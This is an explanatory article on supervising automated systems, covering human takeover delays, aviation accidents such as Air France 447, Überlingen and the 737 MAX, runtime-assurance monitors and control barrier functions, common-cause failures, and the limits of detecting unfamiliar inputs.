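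| 2 seconds | 60 m | The car stops 26 m short |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | The car hits the lorry at 28 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | The car hits it at 79 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | The car hits it at 108 km/h, before the driver has braked |

Two extra seconds before a driver takes over turn a low-speed collision into one that is probably fatal. The average takeover time is therefore a poor measure of safety, because the slowest drivers have the crashes. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the averages in their data, and that collisions are outliers. The spread rises with the average, so when people take longer on average, the slowest take much longer.

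Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a phone or other device, and when they were not doing a visual task. They also took over faster when alerted by sounds or vibrations rather than by a visual signal alone, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

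Urgency makes takeover times harder to interpret. A driver with ten seconds to spare may take six because there is no hurry, so the measured time partly reflects choice. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability from their motivation. They also measured only how quickly people took over, not how well, and a driver who takes the wheel within a second may swerve into the next lane.

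Longer warnings would help with some of this where the software can give them. For example, it can predict the end of a mapped motorway a kilometre ahead, which gives a driver travelling at 30 metres per second 33 seconds' warning. But because it cannot warn of a hazard it has not recognised, the driver has the least time in the cases where human judgment might help most.

Other events end before anyone could respond. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple, expected signal. Protective equipment on a high-voltage line can detect a short circuit and disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second, so even a fully rested engineer who was watching the right dial and expecting a fault would react too late.

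Limits on operators' speed and attention call for different remedies. An alarm can help an operator who has stopped watching a tank that takes an hour to overflow, because there is still time to act. No alarm or training can help with the short circuit. Bainbridge held that failures which develop within seconds and without warning, as they can in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

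### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with the captain on a rest break and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off, and the flight controls went into a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

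The aircraft was still flyable, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

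France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. Bainbridge described much of this situation. Something had already gone wrong, so the pilots had to perform a rare manual task without recent practice and with little idea of the aircraft's state.

The displays also misled the pilots. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the software disregarded its angle measurements at very low airspeeds and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response and could have saved the aircraft, but when the pilot did so, the measured speed rose and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the alarm.

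Faster reflexes would not have prevented this crash, because the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing. They had more than four minutes, compared with the three seconds of a typical driver's takeover, and a correct response in the first minute would probably have been enough. Designers who plan for a handover often measure how long the person takes to touch the controls, but the co-pilot did this quickly and the aircraft still crashed.

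### When people save the machine

People also rescue systems from situations that nobody designed for. Five months before the Air France crash, a flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 about two minutes after it left New York. The crew's checklist for losing both engines was written for much higher altitudes. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck. All 155 people on board survived.

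The New York crew had less time than the Air France crew, but they were busy with the climb, so they already knew their height, speed and surroundings. The loss of both engines was also unmistakable. Sullenberger chose a plan that no designer had written, and the rescue depended on both that choice and the Airbus's software, which kept the aircraft from stalling as he raised the nose for the landing.

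Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. It is hard to know how often they save automated systems, because a successful rescue leaves no crash for investigators to study. Supervisors can be worth having even if they are not very good. Suppose a fleet's software makes ten errors a year that would each cause an accident, and its supervisors catch four but cause one accident by intervening needlessly. The fleet has seven accidents instead of ten. The supervisors stop being worthwhile if they cause more accidents than they prevent, or if the company leaves faults in the software because it expects people to catch them.

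Designers can help people supervise automation better by leaving them something to decide. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew a simulated mission in which the computer either ran the whole attack or found the target and left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots tracked more accurately under both full and partial automation than under manual control, but they responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation. This supports Onnasch and colleagues' finding that the largest losses come when software starts to choose the action.

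Sharing every decision is not a reliable remedy, however. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. When Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results, people's awareness of the situation improved with more automation, but their workload rose and their recovery from failure hardly changed. Bainbridge also described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

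Autopilots can also help a crew think. Bainbridge cites simulator research in which pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft itself planned more deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because they did not have to fly by hand. They planned less when the difficulty was in the flying conditions and the autopilot was dealing with it. A designer might therefore let the automation keep the aircraft steady while the pilots work out what has failed.

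Evidence for better displays is weaker than their popularity suggests. Barshi wants machines to show their current state, the change they are about to make and any reason they cannot make it, so that they do not fail silently. This would have helped the Korean crew. But Onnasch and colleagues compared experiments with different displays and found no clear effect on recovery, though they cautioned that they had too few studies to rule one out. The evidence for sound and vibration is better, at least for getting a driver's attention.

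Some methods of keeping people attentive are crude. Bainbridge warned against creating artificial failures for operators to find, because operators would stop trusting the system. Carmakers use steering-wheel sensors and cameras that alert drivers who let go of the wheel or look away for more than a few seconds. These devices can establish that drivers are facing the road, but not that they are thinking about it.

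Practice is the most direct answer to lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where managers would not accept that, train in a simulator. Drivers responded faster after an earlier takeover, which gives this some support, but that finding concerns speed within one experiment, not skill years later. None of the 18 experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis had let people experience a first automation failure during training, so the meta-analysis cannot show how much of the loss such training would prevent.

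Training operators costs the most when the automation is most reliable. An operator who deals with alarms every day gets practice on the job, but one who faces a real emergency once in ten years needs regular, expensive sessions in a realistic simulator. No instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for working out what is wrong. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

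## How does one machine supervise another in real time?

Bainbridge held that failures which develop within seconds need an automatic response. Engineers can design one fairly easily for a boiler, because they can list most of the ways a boiler fails. They cannot list the ways a neural network that steers a car might fail, or test it in every situation it will meet. The usual solution is runtime assurance, which adds a simple monitor to the complicated controller. The monitor checks the machine many times a second and replaces or corrects commands that would lead to harm.

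### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

The idea works even for sorting a list. Suppose a new sorting program is very fast but may contain errors. A second program checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the original list, which is much easier than sorting. If the output fails the check or arrives too late, an old, slow method that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct list, and gets it quickly when the new program works.

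In a warehouse robot, the same arrangement has four parts:

- The *main controller* is capable but unproven, such as a neural network that steers around shelves and people.
- The *monitor* compares the robot's speed with its distance from the nearest obstacle.
- The *switch* passes commands to the motors, normally from the main controller.
- The *fallback controller* does one simple thing reliably, such as braking in a straight line.

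Only the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller need full verification, meaning evidence that they meet their specification in every case. The monitor rejects any dangerous command from the main controller, and it doesn't matter how the main controller arrived at a harmless one. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* also questioned the practice of writing several different versions of a program in the hope that they won't share a fault. A simple, reliable core matters more than diversity. According to Foo's slides on the paper, which have the same title, Sha showed that splitting a development budget between versions can raise or lower reliability.

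Runtime assurance greatly reduces the work of proving a system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to log that many hours, so test flights alone cannot provide the evidence. With runtime assurance, the safety proof doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. Otherwise, a company that retrains its driving software every month would have to redo the proof each time.

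Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. A robot whose monitor rejects half its commands will get little done and will depend constantly on its last safeguard.

### The last safe moment

A monitor that waits until the machine breaks a limit will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check both whether the machine is within its limits now and whether the fallback controller could still rescue it.

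For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the answer is a short formula. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed, a its braking in metres per second squared, and t the delay before the brakes take effect. The safety margin is

h = d − v²/(2a) − vt

The car covers vt during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so h is the distance that would remain if the fallback controller took over now. The monitor must act before h falls below zero.

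At 10 m/s (36 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 3 metres before the brakes take effect and another 10 metres while stopping, so the last safe point is 13 metres from the obstacle. At 20 m/s it is 46 metres away. Drivers in takeover experiments took an average of three seconds to respond. If a driver had to respond instead, with that delay, the last safe point at 10 m/s would be 40 metres away.

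A real monitor has to switch slightly earlier, because it only checks at intervals. Suppose it runs ten times a second and the main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check. By then the car will be a metre closer, moving at 10.3 m/s, and will need 13.7 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 14.7 metres, because the car could pass the 13-metre point between two checks. Switching at 50 metres would also be safe, but the fallback controller would keep taking over during ordinary driving.

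No formula this short exists for an aircraft that is turning and diving at once. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight, starting each time from the aircraft's present state. Hobbs and colleagues require each simulated path to stay within the limits throughout and to end in a state that the machine can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle for an aeroplane or a standstill for a car. Longer simulations allow the machine more freedom, but their predictions are less accurate because small errors grow along the way.

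Designers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. Some systems return it as soon as the machine is safe again. Others, which Hobbs and colleagues call latched, keep the fallback controller in charge until the machine meets a set condition, such as coming to a complete stop.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to full braking is abrupt, and a machine that works close to its limits would do it often. A *control barrier function* allows gentler corrections. It uses a margin like h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary, and limits how fast the margin may shrink:

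dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses γ, a positive number. If γ is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts with a positive margin never crosses the boundary. A function h is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, the machine can carry out at least one command that meets the condition.

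The safety filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the main controller's. If that controller is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

For the car, the condition limits acceleration to at most (γh − v)/(v/a + t). The table compares this limit with switching for a car travelling at 10 m/s, with γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Switching monitor | Control barrier function |
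|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | 15 m | Does nothing | Allows acceleration up to 2.2 m/s² |
| 23 m | 10 m | Does nothing | Allows the car to hold its speed but not to accelerate |
| 18 m | 5 m | Does nothing | Requires braking of at least 2.2 m/s² |
| 13 m | 0 m | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Requires braking of at least 4.3 m/s² |

The barrier function makes the car brake earlier and more gently. The braking it requires never exceeds 5 m/s², which the car can always achieve. A larger γ would let the car keep its speed for longer and then brake more sharply.

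*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a modified F-16 fighter. The filter blends the pilot's command with one from a fallback controller, which flies a level 180-degree turn. The fallback's share is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant and h is the smallest margin to any limit along a simulated fallback turn. The share is close to zero when that margin is large and reaches one when the margin falls to zero.

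Five flights in September 2024 tested limits on altitude, g-force and the area the aircraft could enter. A pilot tried to break the limits, and Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling while the pilot tried to cross both.

The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the model's. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between pilot and filter. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the pilot less authority there, but chose not to. Singletary has a commercial interest in the results because he runs 3Laws, which develops such technology.

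### What the mathematics guarantees

If the machine starts in a safe state, runtime assurance keeps it in one for as long as it runs, whatever the main controller commands. This guarantee covers only the limits engineers have written down. It doesn't require the machine to finish its task, so a robot that stands in front of a box all day still satisfies it.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

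- The sensors report the machine's position, speed and surroundings accurately, or with errors of a known size.
- The model of the machine is correct, or wrong only in the cautious direction.
- Other objects behave as the model allows. The formula for h assumes that the obstacle stays still, so it would be wrong for a lorry reversing towards the car.
- The monitor, switch and fallback controller run on time, and their commands reach the brakes.

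If rain halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s² but the monitor still uses 5 m/s², the monitor switches at 13 metres. The car covers 3 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. Every part has worked as specified, but the proof only covers a dry road.

Engineers can plan for the worst case instead. A monitor always set for braking at 2.5 m/s² would switch at 23 metres and prevent this crash, but on dry roads it would switch 10 metres too early. Much of the engineering goes into measuring conditions well enough to avoid switching too late or too early.

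### Plants, cars and fighter aircraft

Chemical plants used separate supervising machines long before neural networks became a safety concern. An ordinary control system might hold a reactor at 150°C. A safety shutdown system, with its own sensors, logic and valve, cuts off the feed if the temperature reaches, say, 180°C. Engineers set that threshold far enough below the dangerous temperature to give the valve time to close, for the same reason that the car's monitor acts at 13 metres. Many plants use three sensors and act when two agree, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

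The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, grades them by how often they may fail when needed. A second-level system may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands, and a third-level system between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. These rates are calculated targets, not accident records. A shutdown valve may not move for years, so operators have to test it regularly to check that it hasn't stuck.

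Automatic emergency braking puts a similar monitor in ordinary cars, with the driver as the main controller. Radar or cameras measure the distance and closing speed, and the car brakes if the driver hasn't braked in time. In a 2017 study of US crashes, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes than similar cars without the equipment, while cars that also braked had 50% fewer. The difference suggests how many more crashes a system can prevent when it doesn't rely on the driver to brake, although buyers who chose the equipment may also have driven more carefully. Her later study of pedestrian crashes found about a quarter fewer overall but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night, where the assumption about sensors is weakest.

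The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts at roughly the last moment when this will work, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at that rate of descent. The instructor had understood the danger and reacted quickly, but he could not move the student's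 controls.

Ground collisions account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has since saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. The laboratory helped develop the system, so the 98% is a developer's estimate. The count of rescues is more reliable, although some of those pilots might have recovered without help.

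Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that the system on the F-35A first prompts the pilot, takes control only if the pilot does not respond, and then hands control back. The pilot can therefore go from being on the loop to being out of it moments after the prompt.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a different kind of monitor, the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), usually in the version called TCAS. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, warns the crew of traffic and, if a collision threatens, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that the two crews receive opposite instructions. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, required the equipment on large airliners from January 2003 and on smaller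 ones from 2005.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner heading west and a Boeing cargo aircraft heading north, both equipped with TCAS, were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
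| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev and places the other aircraft on its right, though it is on the left |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, which the controller does not hear |
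| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died, including 60 passengers on the Tupolev. The Tupolev's co-pilot had pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's orders while the Boeing's crew followed those of its collision-avoidance system. Either set of orders would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had dropped about 1,100 feet by the moment of impact, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed beneath it.

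The controller did not know that TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb, because nothing sent its instructions to his screen. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

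Both crews could also find support in their rules. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's crew followed the procedure for TCAS. ICAO's training guidance had favoured TCAS since 1997, as ICAO (2002) reminded its member states after the accident, but other rules were incomplete or contradictory. The BFU counted these flaws in the rules among the causes of the accident.

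ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier near-collision, over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew also manoeuvred against its TCAS instruction after a controller gave a conflicting order. Passengers and crew were injured.

Under the amended procedures, pilots must follow the machine's resolution advisory even if a controller orders something else, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, according to ICAO (2003). They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance.

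In a later case reported by EUROCONTROL (2007), a controller and TCAS again gave conflicting orders. Both crews followed TCAS and passed with 1,080 feet of vertical separation. But the rule still depends on people obeying it. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* describes an experienced crew that began to climb as TCAS instructed, then descended on a controller's instruction and passed an airliner with only 50 feet of vertical separation.

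This is a strong but narrow precedent for giving a machine real-time authority over a person. TCAS has priority for only a few tens of seconds and on one question, where it has fresher information than the controller and can coordinate with the other aircraft. The controller remains responsible for preventing the conflict in the first place.

### Filters around controllers that learn

The systems described so far supervise a person or conventional software. Runtime assurance is also attractive for controllers trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves by trial and error, because their behaviour is hard to verify. Some developers also keep a filter, called a shield, in place during training so that the software's mistakes don't cause damage. The F-16 that Singletary and colleagues used can fly under AI control, but their tests had a human pilot, so they don't show how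 well the filter would work with a learned controller.

A controller that keeps learning in flight can end up working against its filter. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a filter with a learned component that corrects a drone's flight controls when the drone doesn't respond as expected. When the filter changed a command to keep the drone within its roll and pitch limits, the learned component could treat the change as an error and increase its corrections until they reached their maximum, which could make the drone less stable. The solution was to account for the filter's changes in the reference that the learned component tries to match, so that it stopped compensating for them.

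Overriding a learned controller may not improve safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied small drones that had learned to keep their distance from each other while satellite navigation was unreliable. A filter that used a worst-case estimate of the situation and a barrier condition to override unsafe manoeuvres produced no measurable gain in safety. When the learned controller instead received the same estimate as its input and chose its own manoeuvres without being overridden, near mid-air collisions fell by 90%.

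The barrier condition covered only the next step, so it interrupted the multi-step avoidance manoeuvres that the drones had learned. Correcting the input left those manoeuvres intact, but it gives up the main advantage of Simplex, because safety again depends on the unverified component. A designer might use both methods, correcting inputs during normal operation and imposing a hard limit at the last moment when the system can still be kept safe.

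The monitor can be learned too. Test pilots fly hard manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known, so nobody can write an exact formula for h. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) trains a monitor on simulated flights and calibrates it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an alarm threshold from the errors made on past examples. The monitor only alerts the pilot, so safety still depends on the pilot reacting in time. Its assurance is also statistical and holds only if real flights resemble the simulated ones, and engineers run test flights partly to find out how closely they do.

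## When can the supervising machine itself be trusted?

A neural network that steers a car needs a monitor because nobody can prove that it will always steer safely. But monitors fail too, and engineers can't fully verify the ones that learn from examples. Adding more monitors to watch the first doesn't solve this problem, because the last one always runs unsupervised.

Engineers usually reply that a supervisor can be simpler and narrower than the machine it supervises, and independent of it. A simple supervisor has fewer places where mistakes can occur. A narrow one answers a single question, such as whether the car can still stop in time. An independent one is unlikely to fail at the same time as the car's main software. The reasoning behind runtime assurance is that engineers can check such a supervisor thoroughly and don't need another machine to supervise it. This works well for stopping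 distances, but even a simple, narrow supervisor can cause an aircraft to crash.

### How simple can a checker be?

A supervisor can be simple only if checking is easier than doing the job, as it is when checking that a list is sorted or that a vehicle has room to stop. The second check requires knowing the distance to the nearest obstacle. In a warehouse, a laser scanner can measure the gap to the nearest shelf directly. On a street, software first has to work out whether the grey shape ahead is a lorry or the shadow of a bridge. A supervisor that repeats that judgment needs perception software about as complicated as the car's own and just as hard to verify.

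Designers can keep the monitor simple by making it brake for anything solid that its sensor detects. But it will then brake for drifting plastic bags, and needless braking is dangerous on a motorway. If they make it ignore faint echoes, it will brake for fewer bags but may miss a real hazard. So even with a simple rule, designers still have to solve the hard part of the problem in the sensor and its settings.

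### Safeguards that fail together

If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, demands. This low rate is the main reason to have two safeguards, but the calculation is wrong if a single cause can disable both.

Engineers often estimate the effect with one extra number, β, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a common cause. If p is the chance that one safeguard fails, the chance that both fail is

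βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers common causes and the second covers coincidences. For p = 1/1,000:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail about once in | Compared with independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands | – |
| 1% | 91,000 demands | 11 times as often |
| 5% | 20,000 demands | 51 times as often |
| 10% | 9,900 demands | 101 times as often |

At 5%, nearly all joint failures come from the first term, so a third safeguard with the same weaknesses would barely help. All three would still fail together about once in 20,000 demands. Halving the share of common causes would nearly halve that rate. Spending on a separate power supply or a different kind of sensor may therefore improve safety more than buying another copy of the same equipment.

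The Air France A330 that crashed in 2009 had three airspeed probes, but all three were exposed to the same ice crystals. Redundant units can also fail together because they share a power cable, because a technician makes the same mistake on both, or because both design teams followed the same flawed specification.

Two copies of a program are an extreme case, because they contain the same mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that duplicating hardware works well because parts wear out independently, but that duplication doesn't necessarily protect against design faults. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. A wrong answer would then win only if most of the versions made the same mistake at the same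 time.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

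Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching does not explain the result.

Some of the mistakes show how this happens. The programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Their method is correct in pure mathematics, but it failed in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers.

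About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, more testing would make each program more reliable, but a larger share of its remaining failures would coincide with failures in the other programs.

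The experiment used students and a single problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that it is useless. Its supporters still attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. Interest has recently revived because language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), although AI models may share errors too.

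Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that software versions fail independently at the very low failure rates the most critical systems require; the trials would take far too long. Butler and Finelli also find the arguments for assuming independence too weak. Designers therefore have to explain in the safety case which common causes of failure they looked for and how they removed them.

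### The Boeing 737 MAX

A monitor enforces the limits its designers wrote, using the readings it receives. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when that angle became too large. MCAS was simple and had one narrow task, but it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle.

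In October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off. The captain raised it with a switch on the control wheel, which stopped MCAS for five seconds. The sensor still gave the false angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another false reading led to a second crash in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 157.

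On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, with a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. They switched off the motor that moves the tailplane and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that any crew would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but it had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

On all of these flights, the software followed its specification, which allowed it to override the pilots repeatedly based on a sensor reading that nothing checked. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors cannot reveal which one is wrong, but this doesn't matter because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The new version also acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and never pushes the nose down further than pilots can overcome by pulling back.

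Engineers who assess a safeguard need to ask what happens if it acts without cause, as well as what happens if it fails to act. If a chemical plant's safety system closes a valve needlessly, the plant loses a day's production. If an aircraft's supervising system needlessly pushes the nose down near the ground, the aircraft may crash. The aircraft's system therefore needs stricter sensor checks and tighter limits on its power to intervene than the plant's.

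### Recognising the unfamiliar

Autonomous machines are most likely to go wrong in conditions they were not designed for, so a monitor that detects such conditions would help. It is much harder to verify than a monitor that measures speed or distance. Engineers can test a distance monitor at every speed from 0 to 150 km/h and every gap from 0 to 200 metres, because the range of cases is known. Unfamiliar conditions cannot all be listed, because they include everything missing from the training data. Showing that a monitor recognises snow, smoke and a carnival float as unfamiliar is little evidence that it will recognise a collapsed crane.

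Learned software can also rate how familiar an input is in ways that make no sense to people. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then used them to estimate how probable other images were. The models assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

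*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors measure things like a classifier's uncertainty rather than whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier may have low confidence about a blurred photograph of a dog, even though it was trained on dogs, and confidently label an animal absent from its training data as a dog. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that in some settings no learning method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, although it is possible under more restrictive conditions.

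The problem is worse when unfamiliar scenes are rare, because most alarms can then be false. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 scenes, it will usually catch the unfamiliar one, but it will also raise about 500 false alarms. A car that stopped for every alarm would be useless, so the developer would probably raise the alarm threshold, which would make the monitor miss more unfamiliar scenes.

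Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, extend this concern to power, water and transport networks. They argue that designers build AI for uncertainty that statistics can describe, but crises often involve failures that spread in ways nobody modelled. A machine may then do nothing or repeat an earlier response. They would still let machines act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing a power grid within milliseconds, but would require human approval to restore service afterwards. They base their argument on earlier literature and standards and report no tests of their own.

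One partial solution is to monitor the prediction errors that unfamiliar situations can cause. A car can predict where nearby objects will be half a second later and slow down if they turn up somewhere else. Engineers can measure the prediction error and set a limit on it, much as they do for distance. This check will miss an unfamiliar scene that moves as predicted, such as a flooded road with still water.

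### The Iberian blackout

Supervising machines that each work properly on their own can still cause a failure together. On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause and called the event the first blackout in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high.

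Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it, such as a lightly loaded power line, raises the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant halved its output, it also absorbed half as much, which raised the voltage even if it was already too high.

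Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error. It allowed its 400 kV lines to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age (Power Magazine, *Anatomy of a Blackout*). A line could therefore be within its permitted range when generators began to disconnect. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, reports that wind and solar plants on such lines typically disconnect after only about a second at 11% above the nominal voltage.

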